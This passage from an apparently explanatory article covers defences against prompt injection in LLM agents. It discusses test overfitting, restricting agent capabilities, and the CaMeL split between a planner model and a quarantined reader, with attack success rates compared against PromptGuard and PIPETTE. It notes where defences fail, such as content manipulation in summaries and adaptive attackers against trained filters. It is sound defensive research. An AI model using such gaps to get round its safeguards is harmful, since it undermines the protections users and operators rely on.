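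A test becomes less reliable as developers use it to compare more defences, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer builds 20 defences that would all fail 35% of the time in the long run, tests each on 200 requests and keeps the best. By luck alone, the chosen defence will typically fail only about 29% of the time in its test. To avoid this, the developer can use one group of attackers to choose a defence and save another group for a single final test. Those who run the final test should know how the defence works.

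### Limiting what an agent can do

All these methods try to make the attacker model more accurate. Developers can also restrict what an agent is able to do, so that fewer errors in the attacker model matter. If an agent has no means of sending data outside the company, then no prompt injection, including kinds nobody has invented yet, can make it leak data that way, provided that the restriction holds.

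CaMeL applies this principle to agents that do need powerful tools. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted emails and web pages, so text hidden in them cannot add a new action to the plan. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3 4B, five fixed attacks succeeded against CaMeL between 1.0% and 2.9% of the time. Against PromptGuard, they succeeded between 0% and 31% of the time, depending on whether the attack resembled what the filter had learned to recognise. CaMeL's narrower range fits a defence that does not depend on the attacker's wording.

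The restriction hurts performance when the right next step depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to carry out the tasks listed in an email. With CaMeL, the Qwen agent completed 37% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44% for an unprotected agent and 58% for PIPETTE's trained one. On ordinary tasks, CaMeL reduced the Qwen agent's completion rate less, from 62% to 58%, and did not reduce a Llama agent's. PIPETTE also had a lower average attack success rate than CaMeL, 0.5% compared with 1.7%, but these attacks were fixed, and a trained defence is more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps searching.

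Isolation protects the choice of actions better than their content. If the plan is to summarise a web page, a false statement on the page can still end up in the summary. Isolation also does little against jailbreaks in which the answer itself causes the harm. For these, the developer can restrict who may use the model or remove dangerous knowledge from it. But as long as strangers can use a model that is able to write the harmful answer, the defence still depends on predicting well how they will ask for it.
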